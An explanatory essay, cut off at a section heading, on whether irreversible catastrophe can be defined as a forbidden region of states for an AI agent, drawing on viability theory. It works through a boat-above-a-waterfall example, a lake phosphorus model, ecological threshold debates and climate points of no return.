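# Can irreversible catastrophe be defined as a region an AI agent must never enter?

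## What it means to forbid a region of states

An irreversible catastrophe is a severe harm that nobody can undo. One way to keep an AI agent from causing such a harm is to describe every state its surroundings can be in, mark the region of states from which nobody can prevent the harm any longer, and forbid the agent to enter that region. The idea comes from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. Engineers and ecologists have developed it for landing aircraft, robots and fisheries. Their definitions are exact enough that a computer can draw the forbidden region of a small system.

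A state can be harmful, irreversible, or past the point where harm is avoidable, and these properties don't always occur together. A broken window is harmful, but a glazier can replace it. Boiling an egg is irreversible but harms nobody. A car sliding on ice towards a wall is still undamaged, but its driver can no longer stop it in time. A rule against damage alone would permit the slide, and a rule against irreversible change would forbid boiling the egg.

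### States, policies and the viability kernel

A state, written $x$, is a description of the system complete enough that the system's future depends only on $x$ and later actions. For a boat on a river with a steady current, the boat's position is enough. If the current rises after rain upstream, the state must also include the rainfall. A policy is a rule that assigns an action $u$ to every state, and $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $u$ in state $x$.

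People then choose an acceptable set $A$, the states they are willing to be in. The failure set $F$ is everything outside $A$, where the harm has happened. The viability kernel is the part of $A$ from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. With $x_t$ for the state after $t$ steps,

$$\mathrm{Viab}(A)=\{x\in A : \text{some policy keeps } x_t\in A \text{ for every } t\ge 0\}.$$

Everything outside the kernel is the unviable region: the failure set itself, plus the states that have not failed yet but from which every policy fails sooner or later. The capture basin of a target set $C$ contains the states from which the agent can get to the target:

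$$\mathrm{Capt}(C)=\{x : \text{some policy gives } x_T\in C \text{ for some finite } T\}.$$

These terms belong to viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin of the Université Paris-Dauphine developed with several collaborators. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) dates its start to 1976 and describes it as a mathematical translation of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became a rule that allows several possible movements from each state, and necessity became the requirement that the state stay inside given constraints at every moment. Much of control theory looks for the best path from a given start, whereas viability theory fixes a property that paths should have and looks for all the starting points that permit it. Aubin and his collaborators had in mind economies and living organisms, which have to stay within bounds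 and may have no single quantity to maximise.

An agent that starts in the kernel can avoid failure, but a careless policy can still lead it to fail. In his 1999 lecture notes, *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin therefore distinguishes viability, where at least one path stays inside a set, from invariance, where all paths do.

The mathematics does not settle where the acceptable set ends. In *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009) study hake and anchovy off Peru and require both a minimum stock and a minimum catch of each species. A year with too small a catch therefore counts as a failure, just as a year with too small a stock does. A conservationist could drop the catch requirement without changing how the fish are modelled, and would find a kernel at least as large.

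### A boat above a waterfall

For example, suppose a boat is at one of six positions on a river, numbered 0 to 5. Position 0 is a waterfall, and a boat that reaches it stays there. At each step the rower may row up by 1, rest, or row down by 1, and the current then pulls the boat down by 0, 1 or 2, depending on where it was. The boat cannot go above 5 or below 0. The acceptable set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

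| Position | Pull of the current | After rowing up | After resting | After rowing down | Actions that keep the boat in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated deletion finds the kernel. Start with the whole acceptable set, delete every state from which no action leads to a state still on the list, and go on until a round deletes nothing. In symbols, $V_0=A$ and

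$$V_{k+1}=\{x\in V_k : f(x,u)\in V_k \text{ for some action } u\}.$$

The first round starts from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and deletes 1, because every action there ends at the waterfall. Position 2 stays on the list this round, since rowing up leads to 1, which was still on the list when the round began. The second round deletes 2. In the third round, every remaining position has an action that leads to a position on the list. At 3, rowing up holds the rower in place against the current. The procedure stops, and the kernel is {3, 4, 5}.

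The states that remain when deletion stops are exactly those from which an agent can avoid failure forever. Every action in a deleted state leads either to failure or to a state deleted in an earlier round, so failure is eventually unavoidable. Each remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, so the agent can keep choosing such actions indefinitely. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues use this stopping rule to derive a formula for the kernel in their fishery. If both populations at least hold steady when stocks and catches are at their minimum, one round of deletion is enough, and the kernel consists of all pairs of stocks that, after the minimum catch, still meet the minimum one period later.

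Stopping early is dangerous because each list contains the kernel and usually other states too. After one round, the boat's list still includes position 2, which is outside the kernel. The same error occurs when the state varies continuously and a computer has to work on a grid. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard grid method, due to Patrick Saint-Pierre, and notes that its result generally includes some points outside the true kernel, though fewer as the grid gets finer. A finer grid takes much more computation. With 100 points along each axis, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. An engineer can err on the safe side instead, because any set in which every state has an action that stays in the set lies inside the kernel. An engineer who can verify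 only {4, 5}, or only {5}, may therefore rely on that set without knowing the rest of the kernel.

Rowing down from 4 to 3 is irreversible, because the most the rower can do at 3 is stay there. The capture basin of {5} is therefore {4, 5}, which does not contain 3. The move is not fatal, since the boat can remain at 3 forever. At positions 1 and 2, by contrast, the boat is still afloat and in a condition that everyone finds acceptable, but nothing can save it. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) uses a nearly identical toy example, a hovering spaceship with gravity that grows stronger near the ground. One of its states is viable though the ship can never climb back from it, and another has not failed but is certain to. The paper also counts, for each state, the actions that keep the system in the kernel, as in the last column of the table. That count falls from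 three at 4 to one at 3, so after the irreversible move the boat is still safe, but any mistake would doom it.

The example also shows why the ban should cover the whole unviable region, {0, 1, 2}. If only the failure set {0} is forbidden, the agent may rest at 3 and drift to 2, then move to 1, where every action breaks the rule. If every irreversible move is forbidden, the agent may never go from 4 to 3, even if it has good reason to. A ban on the unviable region permits the trip to 3, where the only permitted action is to keep rowing. As long as the agent starts in the kernel and the model of the river is right, this ban always leaves it a permitted action. A safety filter, or shield, is a mechanism that checks each proposed action against the kernel and blocks or replaces any that would take the agent out of it.

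### Two candidate definitions

The unviable region is one candidate for what "irreversible catastrophe" could mean. It treats the catastrophe as the point where failure becomes unavoidable. The other candidate is the unrecoverable region, the states from which no policy ever returns the system to the viability kernel:

$$X\setminus \mathrm{Capt}(\mathrm{Viab}(A)),$$

where $X$ is the set of all states. Here a failure counts as a catastrophe only if there is no way back from it to lasting safety.

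For the boat, both regions are {0, 1, 2}. The two regions coincide whenever failure is permanent. Any path from an unviable state back into the kernel must pass through failure. Otherwise the agent could follow the path without leaving the acceptable set and then remain in the kernel, so the starting state would have been viable. If no path leaves the failure set, the agent can't return to the kernel this way, and every unviable state is unrecoverable.

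Suppose a crew below the waterfall now carries any fallen boat up to position 4. The kernel is still {3, 4, 5}, because positions 1 and 2 still lead over the fall, and the unviable region is still {0, 1, 2}. But some policy now leads back to the kernel from every position, so the unrecoverable region is empty. A boat that drifts from 3 to 2 therefore passes a point of no return only under the definition that uses the unviable region.

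If the crew can carry the boat back only as far as position 2, it goes over the fall again two steps later, and the cycle repeats forever. No single failure is permanent, but the boat never regains a position from which it can stay clear of the fall, so the two definitions again agree on {0, 1, 2}. Kittel and colleagues use the term "eddies" for such loops, in which a system repeatedly visits acceptable states but never reaches the kernel. An outage would count as unrecoverable if the system always broke down again, even if someone always repaired it.

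With the crew that returns boats to position 4, the rower at 3 can either row at every step forever to hold still, or let go, fall once, and then rest at 4. Kittel and colleagues describe this as a choice "between eventual safety and uninterrupted desirability". A ban on the unviable region would require the rower to keep rowing forever, even if one fall would do little damage. A ban on the unrecoverable region would allow the fall, whatever the damage, as long as the boat returns. It also sets no limit on the delay, since a capture basin requires only that the return take a finite time, which could be ten thousand years. Resilience, the capacity to regain an acceptable condition after a disturbance, is a way to assign a penalty or a probability to that return.

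Some of this difficulty comes from how the state is described. If a passenger drowns in the fall, the crew can bring back the boat but not the passenger. A model that records only the boat's position will classify the accident as recoverable. Once the state includes whether the passenger is alive, and the acceptable set requires it, the accident is unrecoverable and the two definitions agree again. The unrecoverable region is therefore the more error-prone of the two to define, because each loss the state leaves out makes recovery look easier than it is.

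### Three readings of "can avoid"

Both definitions depend on whether some policy can avoid failure or return from it. This condition is clear on a river without random events. It is less clear if, at each step, there is a 1 percent chance that a gust pushes the boat one extra position downstream.

The kernel remains {3, 4, 5} if "can avoid" means certain avoidance in the model without gusts, but shrinks to {4, 5} if the boat must be able to avoid the region whatever the gusts do. At 5, rowing up cancels a gust, and at 4 it either cancels one or moves the boat up to 5. At 3, the rower needs full strength to hold against the current, so a single gust pushes the boat to 2. The move from 4 to 3, which was only irreversible under the first reading, enters the unviable region under the second.

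Under the remaining reading, the agent must avoid the region with at least a chosen probability over a chosen number of steps. The chance that the boat is still at position 3 after $N$ steps is $0.99^N$, about 90 percent for ten steps and 37 percent for a hundred. If the required chance of avoiding the fall is 80 percent, position 3 counts as safe for ten steps but unsafe for a hundred.

Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, bring all of this into one framework. They define the kernel as the set of states from which some policy satisfies the constraints up to a final date $T$ with probability at least $\beta$. If only one course of events is possible, this is the ordinary kernel. If the possible courses of events are countable and each has a positive probability, setting $\beta=1$ gives the states from which some policy satisfies the constraints whatever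 happens. They calculate backwards from $T$, finding the action in each state that gives the best chance of satisfying the constraints, based on the chances already calculated for the next step.

Doyen and De Lara give an example with three acceptable positions, −1, 0 and 1. A controller must move the system by one at every step, and a disturbance may also push it by one in either direction, with a probability of 1 percent each way. From either end, the controller steps back to the middle, and no push can then take the system out of bounds. From the middle, it has to step to an end, where a push in the same direction does. Doyen and De Lara put the chance of lasting 40 steps at about 67 percent, which is $0.99^{40}$ and assumes a 1 percent risk at every step. But under the rules they state, only a step from the middle carries that risk, and the system is there about every second step, so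 the chance is about 82 percent. On either figure, a disturbance that looks negligible at any one step adds up to a substantial risk over 40 steps.

Under the probabilistic reading, an agent can follow the rule and still enter the forbidden region. For example, a boat at 3 that satisfies the 80 percent requirement for ten steps may meet a gust on the first step and land at 2, a state the rule was supposed to exclude. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) therefore uses a stricter notion, a set within which a controller can keep the system, from any starting point in the set, with at least the chosen probability. Even then the system sometimes leaves. An agent in a world with chance can promise to take no action whose risk is too high, but it cannot guarantee which state it will end up in.

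The strict standard, avoiding the forbidden region whatever happens, seems natural for a catastrophe. It needs no probabilities, which suits disturbances caused by other people, such as other boats on the same river. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model (2017)* uses this standard to keep an epidemic under a ceiling, assuming that past disturbances never limit what may come next. The standard's weakness is that someone has to list the possible disturbances. The guarantee doesn't cover any that are left out, and if the list includes everything conceivable, there may be no viable state at all. Gao and colleagues point out that the probabilistic version can handle disturbances of unlimited size, for which the strict version is no use. But the probabilistic version requires some knowledge of how likely the disturbances are, which is hard to get for events that have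 never happened.

### Why "never" needs a tolerance or a horizon

Aubin and colleagues write of constraints "that can never be violated". With chance in the picture that word causes trouble. If each step carries the same independent risk $p$ of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in $N$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For a risk of one in a million per step, this is about 63 percent over a million steps and about 95 percent over three million. For any constant $p$ above zero, it approaches certainty as $N$ grows. The standard "never, with certainty" would forbid every state, so it would not help an agent choose between a reckless action and a careful one.

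The risk may not be visible in any single step. Suppose each gust still has a 1 percent chance of occurring but now pushes the boat two extra positions. From position 5, a boat rowed hard can take one gust and recover, but three in a row carry it to 4, then 3, then 1, where it is doomed. Three gusts do at least as much damage from any other position. Whatever the rower does, every run of three steps therefore has at least a one-in-a-million chance of dooming the boat, and over unlimited time the fall is certain. With the weaker gusts, the boat could stay at positions 4 and 5 forever because no gust could push it out of them.

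Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a general form of this contrast. They consider a system with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and independent disturbances that can take any value in a known bounded range. Such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a region that no disturbance in the range can push it out of. Gao and colleagues have a companion result for systems under control. If a controller can keep the system in a set forever with positive probability, that set contains a region where a controller can keep the system forever whatever disturbances occur. Even when such a region exists, the certificate that Wu and colleagues derive from a finite sample of disturbances comes with a bound on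 the probability of failure and a level of confidence that the bound is right.

There is an exception when the risk falls over time. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance over all future years stays below 2 percent. But something has to keep reducing the yearly risk.

Otherwise the requirement needs a tolerance and a horizon. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety (2021)* requires that, at each time $t$, the probability of staying in the safe set throughout the coming period be at least $1-\epsilon$. The period can have the same length at every $t$, or it can shrink as a final date approaches. With a fixed final date, an agent one step from the end is allowed to steer the boat to position 2, because the fall will come after that date. A period of constant length avoids this problem but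 allows the same risk again in each new period. An agent that accepts a 1 percent risk in every period can accumulate a 63 percent risk over a hundred periods.

A risk budget for the system's whole lifetime closes that gap but requires a much stricter limit on each step. To keep the total risk over a million steps below 1 percent, the risk at each step must stay near one in a hundred million, a hundred times lower than the earlier figure of one in a million.

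## A lake that may not recover from pollution

Rain and melting snow carry phosphorus from fertiliser and manure off fields and into lakes. A lake with little phosphorus has clear water, which people can use for irrigation, town supplies and recreation. With too much, the lake turns murky, algae take over and the water can run out of oxygen. Ecologists call clear lakes oligotrophic and murky ones eutrophic. Many lakes have suddenly switched from clear to murky, and some stayed murky after the pollution fell.

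*The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) applies viability theory to a simple model of such a lake. The model is easier to analyze than most systems because it has only two variables and known equations, so a computer can plot its unviable and unrecoverable regions in two dimensions.

### Phosphorus in the water and on the farms

The state consists of $P$, the amount of phosphorus in the water, and $L$, the amount that human activity adds each year. They change according to

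$$\frac{dP}{dt}=-bP+L+r\,\frac{P^q}{m^q+P^q},\qquad \frac{dL}{dt}=u,\qquad |u|\le 0.1.$$

The term $-bP$ means that the water loses phosphorus in proportion to the amount present. The last term in the equation for $P$ represents recycling, in which phosphorus that had settled in the mud returns to the water. Its maximum rate is $r$, and it reaches half that rate when $P=m$. Martin takes $r=1$, $m=1$ and $q=8$ from earlier work on lakes. Because the exponent $q$ is high, the mud releases very little phosphorus until $P$ gets close to $m$, and then releases much more. Recycling adds only 0.004 a year at $P=0.5$, but 0.5 at $P=1$ and 0.96 at $P=1.5$.

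The lake's manager controls $L$ only through $u$, the speed at which inputs rise or fall. This speed has a limit because farmers need time to change their habits, technology and equipment. At a top speed of 0.1 per year, cutting $L$ from 1 to 0.1 takes nine years. So $L$ has to be part of the state. Two lakes with equally clear water can have different futures because the farms around one of them can't cut back in time.

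Martin gives a single manager all the control and does not consider conflicts among users. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2023) addresses those conflicts.

### Reversible, hysteretic and irreversible lakes

If inputs stay constant, $P$ settles where gains and losses balance, which with Martin's values means

$$L=bP-\frac{P^8}{1+P^8}.$$

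The number of solutions depends on $b$, the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus. Martin uses three values of $b$. The thresholds in the table follow from the balance equation.

| Type of lake | $b$ | Clear lake collapses when $L$ rises above | Murky lake recovers when $L$ falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 2 | no sudden collapse at permitted inputs | not applicable |
| Hysteretic | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
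| Irreversible | 0.4 | 0.23 | −0.38 |

When $b=2$, every permitted level of inputs has one equilibrium. The water gets worse as inputs rise and better as they fall, along the same curve.

When $b=0.8$, the lake can be either clear or murky over a range of inputs, depending on its past, which is called hysteresis. If inputs rise slowly, $P$ rises gradually to about 0.74, then climbs to about 1.9 once $L$ passes 0.51. Bringing inputs back to 0.5 doesn't clear the lake, because the mud now supplies about twice as much phosphorus as the farms do. The lake clears only when inputs fall below 0.14.

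When $b=0.4$, the lake collapses earlier and would need negative inputs to recover. A lake with $P$ above about 0.94 would stay murky even if all farming stopped.

"Irreversible" here means that no change in inputs can reverse the collapse. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, notes that dredging the phosphorus out of the mud can restore a lake of this type. Whether the collapse is irreversible therefore depends on the permitted actions as well as the lake, and permitting more actions can turn an unrecoverable state into one that is only expensive to leave.

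### The kernel as a shape on paper

For the numerical results, Martin requires the input $L$ to lie between 0.1 and 1 and $P$ to be at most 0.5. The farmers lose money if $L$ is below 0.1 and exceed a legal limit if it is above 1. The lake counts as eutrophic when $P$ exceeds 0.5. All three bounds are choices, and both lakes tip only at levels of $P$ above 0.5.

With $L$ on the horizontal axis and $P$ on the vertical axis, the acceptable set is a rectangle. The viability kernel is the left-hand part of this rectangle, bounded on the right by a curve that slopes down and to the right. On that curve, the manager must cut inputs at full speed, just as the rower at position 3 had to row at full strength. The lake then follows the curve, which ends where it just touches the ceiling.

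Solving the equations backwards from that point gives the edge. In the irreversible lake, it runs from about $L=0.20$ when $P=0.5$ to about $L=0.46$ when $P=0$. In the hysteretic lake, it runs from about 0.40 to about 0.62. A lake near its ceiling can tolerate much less input than a clean one, which has room to absorb phosphorus while the farmers cut back.

The table shows a lake that starts with no phosphorus, while the farmers cut inputs as fast as they can to the minimum of 0.1.

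| Inputs at the start | Irreversible lake ($b=0.4$) | Hysteretic lake ($b=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | stays below the ceiling | stays below the ceiling |
| 0.5 | exceeds the ceiling for about 2.4 years | stays below the ceiling |
| 0.7 | exceeds the ceiling and never returns | exceeds the ceiling for about 2.7 years |

With inputs of 0.7, the irreversible lake is already in the unrecoverable region even when its water is perfectly clean, so water samples would not reveal the problem. At 0.5, the same lake is in the unviable region but not the unrecoverable one. It will turn eutrophic whatever the manager does, but it will then clear.

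The kernel's edge also depends on how fast the farmers can change. If they can't change at all, the kernel of the irreversible lake ends at $L=0.20$ even for clean water. At Martin's speed of 0.1, the limit for clean water is 0.46, and at twice that speed it would be about 0.59. A law that makes faster cuts possible would therefore enlarge the kernel even if the lake itself stayed the same.

People can also set a ceiling on $P$ that the lake cannot stay below. In the irreversible lake, even the minimum input of 0.1 leads to $P=0.25$ at best. A ceiling below 0.25 would make the kernel empty, so a rule against entering the unviable region would forbid every state.

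### Resilience as the inverse of a cost

Martin then measures how bad each unviable state is by assigning a cost to every path. The cost is zero if the lake stays in the acceptable set throughout, and infinite if the lake is outside it at a final date $T$, here 50 years ahead. If the lake is outside the set at some point but inside it at $T$, people decide what the cost counts. The cost $c(x)$ of a state $x$ is the lowest cost of any path that starts there.

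Resilience also depends on the disturbance that people expect. Martin considers a sudden rise in $P$, such as a spill might cause, with a maximum size. If $D(x)$ is the set of states to which the disturbance can move the lake from $x$, the resilience of $x$ is

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{\max_{y\in D(x)}c(y)}.$$

The formula takes the worst disturbance followed by the best response. Resilience is infinite if the lake stays in the kernel after the worst jump, because the cost is then zero. Resilience is zero if the jump can move the lake to a state from which it can't return by the final date.

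A lake with $L=0.48$ and $P=0.35$ still counts as clear. A jump of 0.15, the maximum in Martin's examples, takes it to $P=0.5$. If the lake is irreversible, it can no longer recover from there, so its resilience is zero. If the lake is hysteretic, it will be eutrophic for a while and then recover, so its resilience is finite.

Martin tries two ways of measuring cost. One counts the years the lake spends above the ceiling and forbids any loss to the farmers. The lowest-cost policy is then to cut inputs to 0.1 as fast as possible and hold them there. In both types of lake, every state with $L$ below 0.1 has infinite cost only because of the rule against losses, since nothing physical would stop the farmers from raising inputs again.

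The other method allows such losses and measures cost as a weighted sum of the losses and the years of murky water. The best policy cuts inputs below the farmers' minimum so that the lake clears sooner, then raises them again. The cut is deeper when the years of murky water have more weight. Every state of the hysteretic lake now has a finite cost, but the irreversible lake still has a region of infinite cost under any choice of weights.

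### A scale between the two definitions

These costs connect the two candidate definitions from the previous section. The unviable region contains the states whose cost is above zero. The unrecoverable region contains those whose cost is infinite, if the final date is far enough away. Between them lies a whole family of regions,

$$\{x : c(x)>\kappa\},$$

one for each limit $\kappa$ on the cost that people will put up with. Someone who finds the ban on unviable states too strict and the ban on unrecoverable states too lax can pick a $\kappa$ in between. An agent that manages the lake might, for instance, be free to risk three years of murky water but not thirty.

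On this scale, catastrophe is the far end of a range of recovery times, and a small change in the assumptions can move a state to that end. If a hysteretic lake has settled into its murky equilibrium at inputs of 0.6 and the minimum input is 0.1, the fastest permitted cuts bring it below the ceiling after about 13 years. If the farmers needed at least 0.14, recovery would take nearly 40 years, because the lake would spend decades near the level where recycling almost balances the losses. At 0.143 it would take more than 80 years, and at 0.15 the lake would never clear.

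With Martin's final date of 50 years, a recovery that takes more than 80 years has infinite cost, the same as no recovery. This may be reasonable for people who live by the lake now, but it makes the boundary of the catastrophe depend partly on how long they are willing to wait. With a longer horizon, the same lake with the 0.143 minimum would count as recoverable at a very high cost instead of unrecoverable.

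A single cost figure also doesn't show what happens during the recovery. De Lara (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, therefore judges the entire path after a disturbance, including the actions taken, and calls a state resilient if some strategy produces an acceptable path. Under this definition, people could reject a recovery that takes too long or ruins the farmers without expressing both harms in the same unit.

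### Distance to a threshold and probability of return

When C. S. Holling introduced resilience into ecology in 1973, he asked how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it moves into another regime. Each stable equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of states that drift towards it if nobody intervenes. The edge of the basin is the threshold. Meyer turns this idea into several measures, including the width of the basin, the distance from its equilibrium to the edge, and the distance from the system's current state to the edge, which ecologists call precariousness.

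In the irreversible lake with inputs fixed at 0.1, the clear equilibrium is at $P=0.25$ and the threshold is at 0.87, a distance of 0.62. With inputs of 0.2, the distance shrinks to about 0.26, and when inputs rise just above 0.23, the clear equilibrium disappears. Someone who tracked only the phosphorus level would miss part of this change, because higher inputs lower the threshold as well as raising the equilibrium.

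Distance doesn't show what happens after the crossing. The hysteretic lake with inputs of 0.3 also has a distance of about 0.62. After a large enough spill, it can recover if inputs are cut deeply enough, but the other lake never will. Distance also assumes a fixed policy. Martin objects that the edge of a basin holds only under the management rule in use, whereas the kernel accounts for every permitted policy.

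The basin view does help explain the effect of repeated small shocks, which Martin leaves aside. Meyer shows that when shocks repeat, how quickly a system returns matters as well as the distance. A slow system may still be far from its equilibrium when the next shock arrives, like the boat in a run of gusts.

In *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics*, Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant (2013) add such shocks to the lake model. They separate everyday randomness, whose probabilities people can estimate, from rare large events, whose probabilities they can't. For the everyday randomness, they use the probabilistic kernel of Doyen and De Lara. They define resilience as the highest probability, across all policies, of returning the lake to this kernel by a given date after a large event.

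The calculations come from Rougé's *Resilience and vulnerability in the framework of viability theory* (2013). Inputs vary randomly around an average that the manager can lower by at most 0.05 per step. The kernel contains the states from which the lake has at least a 99 percent chance of staying acceptable for 1,000 steps, and the deadline for return is 30 steps. In the hysteretic lake, the probability of return is practically 1 from every state considered, so Rougé instead measures how long return takes, which can be more than 20 steps. In the irreversible lake, the probability falls from 1 to 0 as the disturbance grows, and recovery from the states in between depends on chance.

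Rougé also compares cutting inputs at once with waiting until the lake is eutrophic. Waiting leaves the lake in states that look acceptable but are likely to fail eventually. Cutting at once makes many of those states safe, so the kernel is much larger. This is an easy choice in the model because farmers gain nothing from using more than their minimum. Rougé calls the model a "theoretical toy" and warns against using it to judge real lakes. Among other things, it leaves out the slow build-up of phosphorus in the mud and assumes that policies have known and immediate effects.

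Policies can rank differently by probability of return than by cost of return. One policy may usually recover the lake at low cost but occasionally lose it for good, while another costs more but is almost certain to work. Martin's cost is infinite for failure, so comparing policies by their average cost would reject any with the slightest chance of permanent loss. Everyday randomness could give every policy such a chance, so people have to decide how much extra cost a higher chance of recovery is worth.

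### Do real ecosystems have such thresholds?

The lake has an unrecoverable region because the model contains a tipping point. Researchers disagree about whether such points are common in nature. According to *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, the largest test of this question so far grew out of conversations among ecologists some 20 years earlier. Their experiments mostly showed gradual responses, while environmental policy relied on fixed thresholds.

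The team published its results in 2020. It collected 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observational studies, which earlier researchers had pooled in meta-analyses, and sorted them into 36 datasets. Each measurement compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one. Some compare plant growth with and without fertiliser, and other datasets cover warming, drought, land use, fishing and the loss of species. The strength of the disturbance varies within each dataset, so a threshold should show up as a change in the pattern of responses at some strength.

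The team looked for three patterns. In 23 of the 36 datasets, responses changed with the strength of the disturbance, so the disturbances mattered, but the change could have been gradual. In eight datasets, the spread of responses changed suddenly, as one would expect if some sites had crossed a threshold and others had not. In three of those eight, the spread grew only at the most extreme disturbances, and in two it shrank. That left three datasets consistent with a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. No dataset had responses that fell into two separate groups, which would have been the clearest sign of alternative states like the clear and murky lake.

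The result is weaker evidence against thresholds than these counts suggest. The team also ran its tests on simulated data with known thresholds. They worked well on clean data, but with moderate noise the search for two groups lost nearly all its power. Pooling data makes thresholds even harder to detect. In a collection of lakes with values of $b$ between 0.4 and 0.8, individual lakes would collapse at inputs anywhere from 0.23 to 0.51, so the share of murky lakes would rise smoothly with inputs even though every lake jumped. Most of the experiments were also short, rarely lasting more than some tens of generations of the organisms involved.

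A group of resilience researchers made the point about pooling in a published response. They added that there is extensive evidence that particular ecosystems have thresholds, and that managers who know a threshold may exist can keep a distance from it without knowing exactly where it is. People can also set limits on damage where no threshold exists. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2021) replied that such limits are themselves a problem, because of political power and because people tend to go right up to the maximum allowed.

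Long records and short experiments support different conclusions. The papers in a *Special feature* on long-term ecological data use sediments and other evidence to document several past reorganisations of ecosystems under outside pressure. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes part of the dispute to such differences in scale and method, since some researchers look for patterns across many systems while others study the mechanism of one.

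The dispute matters more for the definition based on unrecoverable states than for the one based on unviable states. A state can be unviable without any tipping point, because slow control and a firm limit are enough. In the reversible lake with a ceiling of 0.4, inputs of 1 and $P$ at 0.4, the farmers can't cut inputs fast enough to keep the water under the ceiling, though it will clear afterwards. The unrecoverable region of the irreversible lake, by contrast, exists only because that lake has a second, murky equilibrium. If tipping points are rare, most violations of a limit in such systems will be temporary, and how hard recovery is will matter more than whether it is possible.

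If a lake has a tipping point, its manager still has to find it, and Martin notes that the parameters of such models are very hard to estimate. Suppose a manager believes that $b$ is 0.8 and holds inputs at 0.3, expecting $P$ to settle near 0.38. If $b$ is really 0.4, $P$ keeps rising and passes the ceiling of 0.5. The manager then has about three years to notice the mistake and act before $P$ reaches roughly 0.76, when even the fastest cuts can no longer bring the lake back. A cautious manager could instead plan for every value of $b$ between 0.4 and 0.8, which means using the kernel of the irreversible lake. For a lake at its ceiling, that would lower the highest permitted input from 0.40 to 0.20.

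## The last date for limiting global warming

The lake's forbidden region stays in the same place from year to year because the lake's equations don't change. With global warming, people usually ask instead how long the world can wait before a temperature limit becomes impossible to keep. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C above the pre-industrial level and to try for 1.5 °C. Climate researchers have calculated the last date to start cutting emissions for each limit, which they call a point of no return.

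### Adding the date to the state

If outside conditions change on a timetable, the future depends on the date as well as on everything else in the state, so the date has to become part of the state. The kernel then has a different cross-section at each date. With $A_t$ for the acceptable set at time $t$ and $f_t$ for the rule that gives the next state, the cross-section is

$$K_t=\{x\in A_t : f_t(x,u)\in K_{t+1}\text{ for some action }u\}.$$

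If the constraint ends at a final date $T$, then $K_T=A_T$, and the calculation works backwards from there.

Suppose a dam above the river will open at noon, after which the boat is safe only at position 5. The cross-section at noon is {5}. At every earlier step it is {4, 5}, because a rower at 4 can still move up to 5, while a rower at 3 can't make progress against the current. A boat that stays at 4 until noon is then in the unviable region, even though it hasn't moved.

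Often the date only stands in for something that the state leaves out. Suppose the world can emit a further $B$ tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) before it breaks a temperature limit. It now emits $E$ tonnes a year and can lower that figure by at most $c$ each year. The fastest phase-out takes $E/c$ years and emits $E^2/2c$ tonnes, so the limit is still within reach only if

$$B\ge \frac{E^2}{2c}.$$

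This edge is the same every year, but the last date for starting the phase-out depends on the remaining budget and on how fast people can cut emissions. If the world emits 42 billion tonnes a year and can lower that rate by at most 2 billion tonnes each year, it will emit another 441 billion tonnes during the phase-out. With 600 billion tonnes left in the budget and steady emissions, the world reaches the edge in just under four years. If it could cut twice as fast, it would have nine years.

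### From grids to scenarios

The Saint-Pierre algorithm applies the repeated deletion described in the first section to a grid of states. For each grid point and action, it calculates where the system will be after a short time step. To allow for rounding and the curve of the path, it treats every grid point within a certain distance of that position as a possible next state. An unsafe point can stay on the list if just one of these possible next states is safe, so the computed kernel tends to be slightly too large.

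No computer could apply this method to a detailed climate model. PlaSim, a fairly simple one from the University of Hamburg, has about 100,000 variables. Even with two grid points per variable, the total number of points in the grid would have more than 30,000 digits.

Van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, therefore gave up drawing the region. They picked a family of plans for cutting emissions, followed the most drastic one forward from each possible starting year, and noted when it stopped being enough. They still needed a quick way to find the temperature under each plan. For this they used 200 PlaSim runs in which CO₂ suddenly doubles. These runs show how strongly a push on the climate still affects the temperature $\tau$ years later, a quantity written $G(\tau)$. If the effects simply add up, the average warming under any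 other history of pushes $F$ is

$$\Delta T(t)=\int_0^t G(\tau)\,F(t-\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The same runs give the spread around this average, and hence the probability of staying under a limit.

With this shortcut, the calculation checks only whether any plan in this family works, rather than whether any policy does. If people could carry out a better plan that the family leaves out, the true last date is later than the calculated one.

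Random sampling also avoids the need for a grid. In *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015) start a model from many random states and count how many of the resulting paths stay acceptable. With 10,000 starts, the sampling error is at most about half a percentage point, however many variables the model has. But this method estimates only the size of the safe set, not its shape, and assumes that nobody intervenes along the way. A safety filter must determine whether a particular state is safe under the best available policy.

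### Two definitions of the last date

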